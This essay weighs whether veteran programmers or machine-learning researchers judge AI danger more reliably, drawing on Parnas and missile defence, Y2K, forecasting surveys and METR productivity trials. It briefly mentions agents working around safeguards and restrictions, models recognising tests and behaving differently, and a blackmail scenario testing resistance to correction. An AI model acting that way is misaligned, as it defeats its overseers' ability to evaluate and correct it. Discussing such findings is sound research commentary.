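A programmer who knows the Therac-25 case won't say "just a bug" lightly, and will want a safeguard that doesn't depend on the software. A metal block that stopped the beam in 1985 would have stopped it every time. The case is less helpful for understanding a system that looks for ways around its safeguards, as some of the agents did in 2026.

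### Software that has to work the first time

In June 1985, David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. He had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years and had no objection to defence research. In eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he argued that nobody could ever trust the software the plan needed.

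He started with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. An engineer can test a bridge at a few loads and trust it at the loads in between, because a small change in load causes a small change in strain. In a program, changing one input can completely change its behaviour. Testing every combination of inputs isn't possible either. A program with only 50 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2⁵⁰ combinations, and testing them all at a million a second would take nearly 36 years.

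Parnas wrote that people still manage to use software because "programming is a trial and error craft". Companies release a program when they are finding new errors slowly enough, and fix the rest while people use it. The US Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter to fix errors. Missile defence would not allow this, because nobody could test the system realistically without a nuclear war, the enemy would choose the decoys, and the battle would end before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas argued that nobody would ever have good reason to believe the system would work, though he didn't say it would certainly fail.

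John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed. In his draft notes *Computing for SDI* (1985), he argued that no law of computer science limits how large a reliable program can be, and that engineers could simulate conditions harsher than real ones and prove parts of the program correct. He noted that AT&T's telephone-switching software was about as long as the proposed program and had worked when the company turned it on, without a full end-to-end test. He also argued that a defence needn't be perfect to deter an attack. An official panel, the Eastport Study Group (1986), sided with the optimists. AT&T is a good counterexample on size, but a telephone company can repair its network after a failure and doesn't face an enemy building decoys to defeat it.

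Here the veteran programmer was the pessimist and the AI researcher was the optimist. Parnas's reasons resemble those that worried researchers now give about superintelligence. They say it would have to be safe the first time, in conditions nobody can rehearse, with little time to step in. A programmer who agrees with Parnas about missile defense should be suspicious of anyone who promises to control a superintelligence, if one can exist.

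Parnas himself didn't apply the argument that way. In slides for a talk about AI (Parnas, 2018), he mentioned fears that AI would make people superfluous but wrote that his own concerns were "very different". He expected AI methods to make software even less trustworthy.

### "Not designed for antagonistic users"

Parnas began to distrust AI early. In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Communications of the ACM, he recalls examining a 1967 doctoral thesis about a program that supposedly understood drawings and questions about them. The program worked when its author demonstrated it, but Parnas asked to try it and made it fail repeatedly. The thesis supervisor, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, replied that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users".

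By 1985 Parnas had seen this often enough to describe a pattern. A researcher would write a program that handled a few obvious cases brilliantly and leave the others for future work, but the improved program never appeared. Parnas was just as tired of "automatic programming", which people had been promising since the 1940s, when it meant a machine that punched the right holes in a paper tape. Each later version turned out to be a new programming language, and people still had to write the program in it.

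Programmers who have lived through several rounds of this learn to ignore demonstrations. A post from the late 2010s, also in Communications of the ACM, argued that computer scientists have a professional duty to tell the public that AI's "most menacing risk is stuff that does not work". It showed that Google Translate translated the Russian for "Natasha loves Alex" as "Alex loves Natasha".

The habit of doubting promises of "automatic programming" works well until someone keeps one, because fifty years of bad demonstrations taught nobody how to recognise a good one. People now describe a program in English and an AI system writes it, which is much closer to what the term always suggested.

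### The year 2000

Older programs often stored years as two digits, so they couldn't tell 2000 from 1900. In one story, a British supermarket's computer rejected a delivery of tinned meat in the late 1980s because the meat appeared to be nearly 90 years old. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the amount organisations spent preparing for the new year at about $300 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

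Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international work on the Y2K problem, thinks so little went wrong because of the repairs. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes the faults companies found. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its car plants forward to 31 December 1999. The security system shut down and wouldn't let anyone in or out, and the equipment that recorded working hours also failed.

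The economist John Quiggin predicted that Y2K would be a non-event and still thinks the panic was unjustified. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argues that most of the spending was, in retrospect, unproductive or misdirected. His best evidence is that the schools, small businesses and whole countries that did little to prepare had no serious trouble. Crooked Timber's *An echo of Y2K* (2009) adds that many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, before they had finished the repairs, and had no serious problems either.

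That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the organisations that did least often had least to lose. A school can correct a misdated letter, but a medical laboratory must run urgent tests on samples that spoil. An engineer who wrote laboratory software replied to Quiggin that his team had found faults that would have affected such a laboratory. The countries are harder to explain this way, since they also had banks and power stations.

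Thomas quotes figures from the food company Kraft that show how people could honestly remember the same work so differently. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and 4% of those, about three, had a fault. More than 99% of the tests found nothing, but Kraft considered every controller critical, and nobody could have known in advance which three to fix. Thomas also saw some suppliers profiteer by refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to replace it.

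Quiggin writes in *Y2K*, a later essay, that programmers in large organisations remember a huge effort that worked completely, while most other people remember a false alarm. A programmer can therefore cite the year 2000 as a reason to ignore warnings about AI or as a reason to act on them. Neither comparison is close, because everyone knew what the Y2K fault was and when it would occur, and Chrysler could find its own faults by setting its clocks forward. There is no equivalent test for whether people will lose control of AI.

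### Whose job is the harm?

Programmers cope with large systems by dividing them into modules, so that each person can work on one piece without knowing how the others work inside. Parnas was an early advocate of this practice. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, argue that it also affects how people think about harm. The 27 AI engineers they interviewed readily agreed that AI could hurt people, but usually thought preventing the harm was somebody else's job.

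One engineer compared himself to a man who makes pipe-making equipment and didn't see how he could stop a customer from using the pipe for gun barrels. Another, who built translation demonstrations, thought the client who put the system into use had final responsibility. A technical lead at a company with military customers was glad that programme managers dealt with users, because he could "turn a blind eye" to some of the social questions.

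This doesn't separate programmers from researchers, because many of the people interviewed had graduate degrees in machine learning. One of the most detached was an academic who had improved a general training method and liked its "endless" possible uses.

*This is Just a Prototype* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) found a similar attitude in three Finnish healthcare projects. The developers felt responsible for fixing bugs and meeting deadlines. None of the teams had discussed how their system might affect people, although they were trying the prototypes with real customers and one was a diagnostic aid. "It is just a prototype," one developer explained. The researchers conclude that the projects showed "complete ignorance" of ethical questions, but eight interviews are limited evidence for such a strong claim. At least five of the eight people were juniors, so the study also reveals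 little about veterans.

The habit of taking responsibility only for one's own module matters for loss of control over AI. Such a loss could arise from the combination of a model, a set of tools, some instructions and a permission, even if each looked fine to the person in charge of it. Widder and Nafus also noticed that developers recognised harm once they stepped outside their role, so the same programmer might answer a question about AI danger differently as an engineer than as a parent.

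### Abilities nobody programmed

The surprise that shaped machine-learning researchers was that neural networks worked at all. David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, first heard about them in 2009, in a five-minute talk that ended with the conventional wisdom that "they don't work". Krueger's *Diary of a Doomer* (2026) describes taking Geoffrey Hinton's online course three years later, when Hinton's team had just won the leading image-recognition contest by an unprecedented margin. In one afternoon, Krueger went from thinking human-like AI was at least a century away to thinking it was a couple of decades away.

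Making the same kind of network bigger produced more surprises. In 2020 OpenAI trained several sizes of GPT-3 to predict text, and nobody wrote a rule for addition into any of them. The version with 13 billion weights could add two-digit numbers correctly about half the time. The version with 175 billion weights added them correctly almost every time, and it got most three-digit sums right too.

Part of that jump may come from the scoring. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many sudden abilities look gradual when researchers measure them differently. If a model gets each digit right 50% of the time, it gets a whole three-digit answer right about 13% of the time. At 90% per digit, it gets about 73% of answers right. Steady progress on digits therefore looks like a leap in arithmetic. But a user cares about the whole answer, and someone who had tested only the smaller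 model would still have been surprised.

A researcher with this history isn't reassured by a list of things AI can't do yet. But the history can also mislead, because researchers remember the methods that kept improving better than the many that stalled. And when a model unexpectedly learns to add, that is no evidence that it has goals.

### Alchemy

Researchers often can't explain why their methods work. In a prize acceptance speech at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google complained that the field had become alchemy. He said alchemists found useful ways to make glass and dye cloth while believing false theories. Methods like that might be good enough for a photo-sharing service, he argued, but not for healthcare. He and his co-author Benjamin Recht later repeated an engineer's story about a model whose error rate rose from under 25% to almost 100%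 because another team had changed how the software rounded numbers.

Yann LeCun called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that theory usually comes after invention, and that engineers built steam engines before anyone understood thermodynamics. He said attitudes like Rahimi's had led most researchers to abandon neural networks for a decade or more, despite good evidence that they worked.

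LeCun was right about the history, and waiting for a theory would have held the field back badly. But steam engines also support Rahimi's case, because their boilers killed many people while engineers were still learning why they burst. Neither man was arguing about extinction. Rahimi wanted reliable foundations, much as Parnas did, and LeCun has spent his career working on systems nobody fully understands without becoming afraid of them.

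### Winters, and a question researchers stopped asking

AI researchers who lived through the field's downturns, known as AI winters, had also learned to distrust promises, much as Parnas had from bad demonstrations. Governments cut funding in the 1970s when early programs disappointed them, and the market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s.

Krueger thinks the AI winters also explain why the field dismissed extinction risk for so long. By 2012, Krueger writes in *Facing AI extinction*, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had narrowed their ambitions to tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the danger, researchers treated it as science fiction.

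Krueger went to Montreal in 2013 hoping that the experts had good reasons not to worry about AI. He found that they mostly hadn't thought about it. Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, said that people read too much science fiction, and once argued that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger adds that deep-learning researchers had been underdogs for years and didn't want to hear that their success might be bad news. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, was already warning about the danger, but they dismissed him as belonging to an older school of AI. Krueger later told Canada's parliament that the subject had been taboo and that researchers had feared raising it would hurt their careers.

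Krueger is a campaigner recalling arguments he was in, but other evidence fits his account. At a public event described in *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018), Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, said that worry about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. In the first AI Impacts survey, most of the 118 machine-learning researchers who answered a question about public concerns thought those concerns rested largely on misunderstandings. Grace (2017) summarised the reasons that 74 of them gave, which match the programmers' argument about AI's weakness. The researchers said that current systems failed at slight variations on the tasks they could do, and that even a machine that could live successfully as a rat seemed wildly ambitious.

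Grace suspected that some of them were answering a claim nobody had made. They took it for granted that people shouldn't worry about a danger decades away, so they assumed anyone who worried must think it was close.

Krueger's history is a good reason to give the old dismissals little weight, since people who haven't considered a question can't have answered it well, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real. Critics give a similar account of the worried side, citing the influence of science fiction and wealthy donors where Krueger cites AI winters and taboos. The field's judgement also wasn't absurd at the time, since Krueger himself thought human-like AI was a century away until Hinton's course.

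### Who gains from each opinion?

People on both sides like to explain the other side's views by self-interest. Most of those involved could gain from either answer.

| | Reason to play the danger down | Reason to play it up |
|---|---|---|
| **Programmer** | If AI is weak, their job is safer | Strict rules on AI might protect their job |
| **Researcher at an AI company** | Rules could slow their work and make their shares less valuable | A dangerous product sounds like a powerful one |
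| **Academic ML researcher** | Colleagues may mock the subject | It brings attention and some grants |
| **AI safety researcher** | Moderate views may be more welcome at AI companies | Their funding depends on people taking the danger seriously |

A programmer who fears for his job might call AI useless or call it a menace that governments should restrain. Self-interest could motivate either claim, so it can't explain why he chose one over the other. In machine-learning research, talking about extinction could damage a young academic's career in 2013, but by 2026 some people did it for a living. Andrew Ng's complaint about companies that profit from fear and Krueger's complaint about the old taboo could therefore both be accurate.

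Having a financial interest in a warning doesn't make the warning false either. Thomas earned money from the year 2000 problem, but Chrysler's plant would have locked whether or not he was honest. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, makes the opposite mistake about people who doubt that AI is dangerous. He compares them to other kinds of scientific sceptic, looks for the root causes of their doubt and suggests ways to reduce it. This is useful only if the doubters are wrong, which is in dispute.

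Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, is an example of how poorly interests predict opinions. *Worth Reading* (2023) quotes him comparing an AI assistant to "a cocky graduate student", well read but "sloppy and unreliable". In *AI for software engineering*, Meyer (2025) still considered invented answers an overwhelming obstacle to programming with AI. The remedy he proposed, formal specification and mathematical proof, suited his interests, since he has worked on both for decades. But he has since published a post called "Yes, AI is intelligent. Prove me wrong.", in which he suggests that people who deny this are frightened and running out of arguments.

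## Whose forecasts about AI have held up?

Nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none of the kind people argue about has happened. Both professions have a record of predicting what AI would be able to do, and it isn't very good. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts were decades too late for some feats of mathematics and too early for some feats of robotics. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, and the machine-learning experts who tried to predict the result were even further off.

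### Ten years after the first survey

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when a leading laboratory would be able to make AI do each of 32 tasks. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers. A random half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 50%, and the other half gave the chance within ten years. Those ten years are now up. Here are six tasks with fairly clear outcomes:

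| Task | Even chance by | Chance within ten years (other half) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 70% | Pluribus, a poker program, beat top professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | About 2022 | 55% | In 2022 an unusually fast robot folded 30 to 40 garments an hour |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2023 | 25% | ChatGPT came out in November 2022 |
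| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 50% | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 5% | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, when the best student had scored 90 |
| Prove theorems good enough for top journals | 2066 | 5% | An OpenAI model proved such theorems in 2026 |

The researchers were about right on poker and too optimistic about laundry. They expected AI to take twice as long as it did to write simple code, and they were wrong about the Putnam by a quarter of a century. AI has only partly achieved the task in the last row, because the researchers had to imagine a system that also chose which theorems to prove. Many of the other tasks are harder to judge, such as providing phone banking "without annoying customers more than humans".

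The history essay shows another problem with grading these forecasts. Researchers who gave a number of years were almost exactly right, while those who gave a probability thought the task unlikely by 2026. Across the whole list, the half who gave years thought 28 of the 32 tasks had at least an even chance within ten years, and the half who gave probabilities thought so of only 16. The questions were assigned at random, so the profession made two quite different forecasts. More than half of the respondents also guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about human-level AI, although the answers varied a lot.

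Grace's team combined the answers from both kinds of question to get an overall date for human-level AI, and repeated the exercise in 2022 and 2023. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reached 50%:

| Survey | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

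Researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every job about 70 years after they could do every task. Those forecasts are inconsistent, because machines that can do every task can do every job. The predicted date for every task hardly moved in six years of rapid progress, then came forward by 13 years in a single year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. Researchers had seen earlier language models, but apparently it took a widely used product to change many of their minds.

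The 2016 respondents were most cautious about their own work. They gave an even chance of automating the job of AI researcher within 50 years, and no chance within ten. The ten-year forecast has held so far, since METR thought in 2026 that even Claude Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research. Some forecasters now expect AI to be able to do so next year.

### Experts against superforecasters

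In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. Others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. On AI, both groups had expected much less than what happened. This table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result:

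| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, but the results aren't independent. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, which raised every score, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

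The experts' lead may also be partly due to optimism about technology, since people who expect their own field to move quickly will seem to have forecast well if it does. On climate questions, the experts again expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this made them less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more.

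Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either.

### Was scaling supposed to stop working?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 AI researchers. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

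The best models then had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. That increase doesn't test the prediction, because an AI system can get far better at software without having general intelligence. The researchers also didn't say how long scaling would have to fail before their prediction counted as correct.

Researchers can also disagree about what counts as a current approach. Today's agents combine large models with reinforcement learning, tools and long chains of written reasoning. All of these existed in early 2025, though developers have improved them since. If such a system reaches general intelligence, one researcher will say that scaling worked, and another will say that scaling was not enough without the improvements.

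The reasons behind the prediction are easier to check. The AAAI's list of weaknesses, as reported by Brookings, includes long-term planning, continual learning and dealing with the physical world. Agents have improved greatly at completing long tasks, but they remain weaker at work that can't be scored automatically. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks in METR's November tests. Someone in the 76% could reasonably keep their opinion.

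Brookings' own commentary from July 2025 has held up poorly. It said that language models showed "no signs of the exponential improvements characteristic of 2022 and 2023", but the gold-medal result came later that month. It also found "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Fourteen months later, OpenAI had a system that could carry out some well-defined research tasks lasting several days.

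### Programmers predict the future of programming

In a 1978 essay on the "foolishness" of programming in natural language, the programmer Edsger Dijkstra suspected that machines people could instruct in English or Dutch would be as hard to use as to make. They took more than forty years to make but turned out to be easy to use. His complaint that ordinary language is imprecise still applies, since AI agents sometimes do something other than what the user asked for.

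Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a huge IBM operating system, was more careful. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), he predicted that no single technique, including AI and automatic programming, would make programmers ten times more productive within a decade. He was right, but his forecast only covered the years up to 1996. A programmer who repeats it today is making a new prediction, which has to be judged separately.

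A randomised trial at METR is a better test than two famous essays, which can't represent a profession. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do real work on large open-source projects. Most were veterans with over ten years of experience, and on average they had worked on their project for five years.

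The developers listed 246 tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Something like a coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues also described the study to experts in machine learning and economics, and offered them money for accurate guesses about the result. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the answers come to:

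| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | 61 |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers, before the work | 76 |
| Developers, after the work | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

AI made the developers about 19% slower, but they finished the study believing it had made them about 20% faster. They misjudged the tool even though they were fairly good at estimating how long tasks would take, and their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times. Perhaps using AI felt faster because it took less effort, as some of them reported.

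These veterans were too optimistic about AI, although veterans are usually criticized for being too skeptical of it. The machine-learning experts were even more optimistic. They knew more about models, but they lacked the veterans' five years of experience on a project with a million lines of code and strict reviewers. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.

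The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not apply to smaller projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

### The slowdown didn't last

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer AI tools. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI now seemed to cut task time by 18%. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%. Both estimates were compatible with no effect.

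METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One said he avoided submitting jobs that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. Lower pay, at $50 an hour, may also have put people off. METR concluded that developers were probably getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

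METR's later studies each measure something slightly different. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that a coding agent had cut the time seven of METR's technical staff needed for the tasks they gave it by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The staff chose those tasks themselves, so METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the real benefit. In a survey in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and the value of people's work, since finishing more tasks doesn't help much if the extra tasks hardly matter. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that the 349 respondents thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's researchers, who knew about the false impressions in the first trial, gave the lowest figures.

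By November, METR was instead comparing two AI models. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot didn't include anyone working without AI.

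AI also speeds up a company less than it speeds up its programmers. Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms for *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* and found that AI raised coding productivity more than it raised the firms' software output. At firms that used agents, people took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes.

The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as evidence about AI in December 2026. The finding that people can't easily tell how much AI helps them has held up better, because nothing in the later studies suggests this has changed.

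### 2027 or 2050?

Current forecasts of very capable AI differ by more than twenty years. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel predicted when most of its members would agree that general intelligence exists. The paper defines general intelligence as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave such agreement an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

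Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had been more doubtful about AI than the experts, so that difference has disappeared or reversed.

One of the panel's short-term forecasts already looks too low. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model that could manage 3 hours and 6 minutes, nearly reaching the forecast with almost eight months to go.

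The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much earlier dates than the panel does. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. That is a higher standard than the panel's, so the two groups disagree by more than the difference in their dates.

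The project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, a change they expected to take a year would take about 18 months. This is a respectable result for such an aggressive forecast, though they graded it themselves.

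*A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that the AI Futures Project's forecasters pushed their dates back during 2025 and then brought them forward in 2026. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, but a date that moves by a year and a half in one quarter can easily move again.

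The main reason for November's change was an 11-week study in which METR examined how fast Anthropic was improving its models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November at less than 4%. If METR is right, even the people who expected the fastest progress underestimated it.

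METR's estimate may be wrong. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. A forecast that depends heavily on one such study should have a wide margin of error.

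### From capability to danger

The 2022 tournament, the nearest thing to a test, gives little support for relying on the people who best predicted AI's abilities to judge how dangerous it is. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate quarter of forecasters weren't consistently more or less worried than the rest.

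As a group, the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The experts did better on the AI questions, but this gives only limited support for trusting them more, because all four AI outcomes came from the same run of fast progress and the experts' optimism about technology had made them less accurate on climate. Only 38 questions had answers, and most weren't about AI, so the test could have missed a modest link between forecasters' accuracy and their estimates of risk.

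The link might be weak because forecasters can agree about what AI will be able to do but disagree about what happens afterwards. Suppose two forecasters both give an 80% chance that AI will outperform professionals at most work by 2040. One thinks that people would then have a 10% chance of permanently losing control, and the other thinks the chance is 0.01%. Their overall estimates are 8% and 0.008%, a thousandfold difference, but their capability forecasts will get the same score in 2040.

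Between AI Impacts' 2016 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecast for human-level AI moved 14 years earlier, but their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both. Either they thought the date had little to do with the danger, or 5% is the answer people give when they don't know.

A wrong forecast about AI's capabilities weakens any argument that relied on it. A programmer who was calm in 2020 because he thought AI would never write a working program now needs another reason to be calm. But if he was calm because he trusts people to notice failures and repair them, he can keep that reason even if he misjudged when AI would win a mathematics medal, since that mistake has no bearing on whether a repair will work.

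## When does experience make a judgement of danger reliable?

Programmers who trust people to notice and repair failures have usually watched them do it hundreds of times. That experience justifies their confidence more on some questions about AI than on others. Psychologists have studied when experience makes judgement reliable among firefighters, nurses and stockbrokers. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, psychologists have broadly agreed since the 1990s that experts develop good judgement only under certain conditions.

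The best-known account of those conditions came from two psychologists who expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how experts' intuitions go wrong, and Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuitions were excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they concluded that an intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold:

- The environment is regular enough to contain reliable clues about what will happen.
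- The person has had enough practice to learn those clues, with quick and clear feedback.

### A burning house and the next twenty years

Klein and his colleagues studied how fire commanders choose a plan. Most commanders considered only one, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. A commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plan that suited it and imagined carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem, he changed the plan. This works because a burning building usually gives some warning before it collapses, and a commander soon finds out whether he read the signs correctly.

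People with this kind of skill can't always explain it. Nurses in a unit for newborns could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found real clues, some not yet in the medical literature. So a veteran programmer who has a bad feeling about a system may be right even without an argument for it.

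Long-range political forecasters had plenty of experience too. Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years studying their predictions and found that they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment the forecasters were trying to predict, because history depends too much on accidents. Their example is that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but nobody can say how.

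People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with such misleading feedback "wicked".

Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure when he assessed new candidates.

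An expert can also be good at one task and poor at a similar one. Auditors may judge unpaid bills well but signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail. The question of whether veteran programmers are experts on AI danger is therefore too broad to answer.

### Five questions about AI

The table divides it into five. Nobody seems to have measured how much feedback each profession gets, so the entries are judgements based on what the jobs involve. Someone who does both jobs gets feedback from both.

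| Question | Programmers' feedback | Machine-learning researchers' feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Will this deployed system fail? | Frequent and quick | Quick in tests, patchy after release |
| Can this fault be fixed? | Clear for code, unclear for models | Quick but sometimes misleading |
| What will models be able to do next year? | Slow and informal | Slow, with some early clues |
| Will a trained model resist correction? | Very little | Some, from today's models |
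| Could AI cause extinction? | None | None |

Programmers who look after live systems see many failures and learn about them within minutes. This experience applies to AI products too, so a company should listen if someone who has run payment systems for twenty years dislikes the idea of giving an agent access to customer records. But even these programmers may go a whole career without seeing a fault that appears once in thirty years. Researchers see test scores soon after training a model, but how much they learn after its release depends on where they work. Those at AI companies hear users' complaints, while an academic may never learn how well a model from one of her papers worked in a hospital.

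A programmer who fixes a fault in code can test the fix within minutes. If the fault is in a model's weights, she may see complaints stop after a fix but not know whether the model would do something similar in other situations. Researchers can retrain the model and measure it again, often within days, but the model may recognise the test and behave differently. As with the typhoid doctor, the test then helps produce the result the tester expected. Researchers who know about this problem can look inside the model for signs that it recognises the test.

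Anyone who predicts what models will do a year from now gets one result a year, so ten years of practice gives ten results, perhaps as many as a busy fire commander gets in a month. Those results aren't independent if they all come from one period of fast progress. Programmers try each new model, but few write down beforehand what they expect from it, so they can easily misremember what they expected. Even daily use gives poor feedback. In METR's first trial, veteran programmers thought a tool had helped them when it had slowed them down. Researchers get some early clues by training small models and seeing how performance improves with size.

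A programmer with thirty years' experience has probably never seen an ordinary program resist correction. Security engineers have seen malicious software reinstall itself after being deleted, but only because a person wrote it to do so. Programmers who supervise AI agents may now see one work around a restriction, which gives them some relevant experience. Researchers can deliberately test whether models resist correction, as Anthropic did with its blackmail scenario, and they can repeat the test on many models and get results quickly.

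The more worrying question is about models far more capable than today's. Kahneman and Klein give the example of experienced firefighters at a skyscraper fire where the heat shielding around the building's supports has unexpected damage, a situation they have never faced before. Experiments on today's models may prepare researchers well for later ones, or may leave them as unprepared as firefighters who have practised only on houses. Kahneman and Klein add that recognising an unfamiliar situation is itself a sign of expertise.

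Neither programmers nor machine-learning researchers get feedback on their judgements of extinction risk. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, and if one did, nobody would be left to learn from it.

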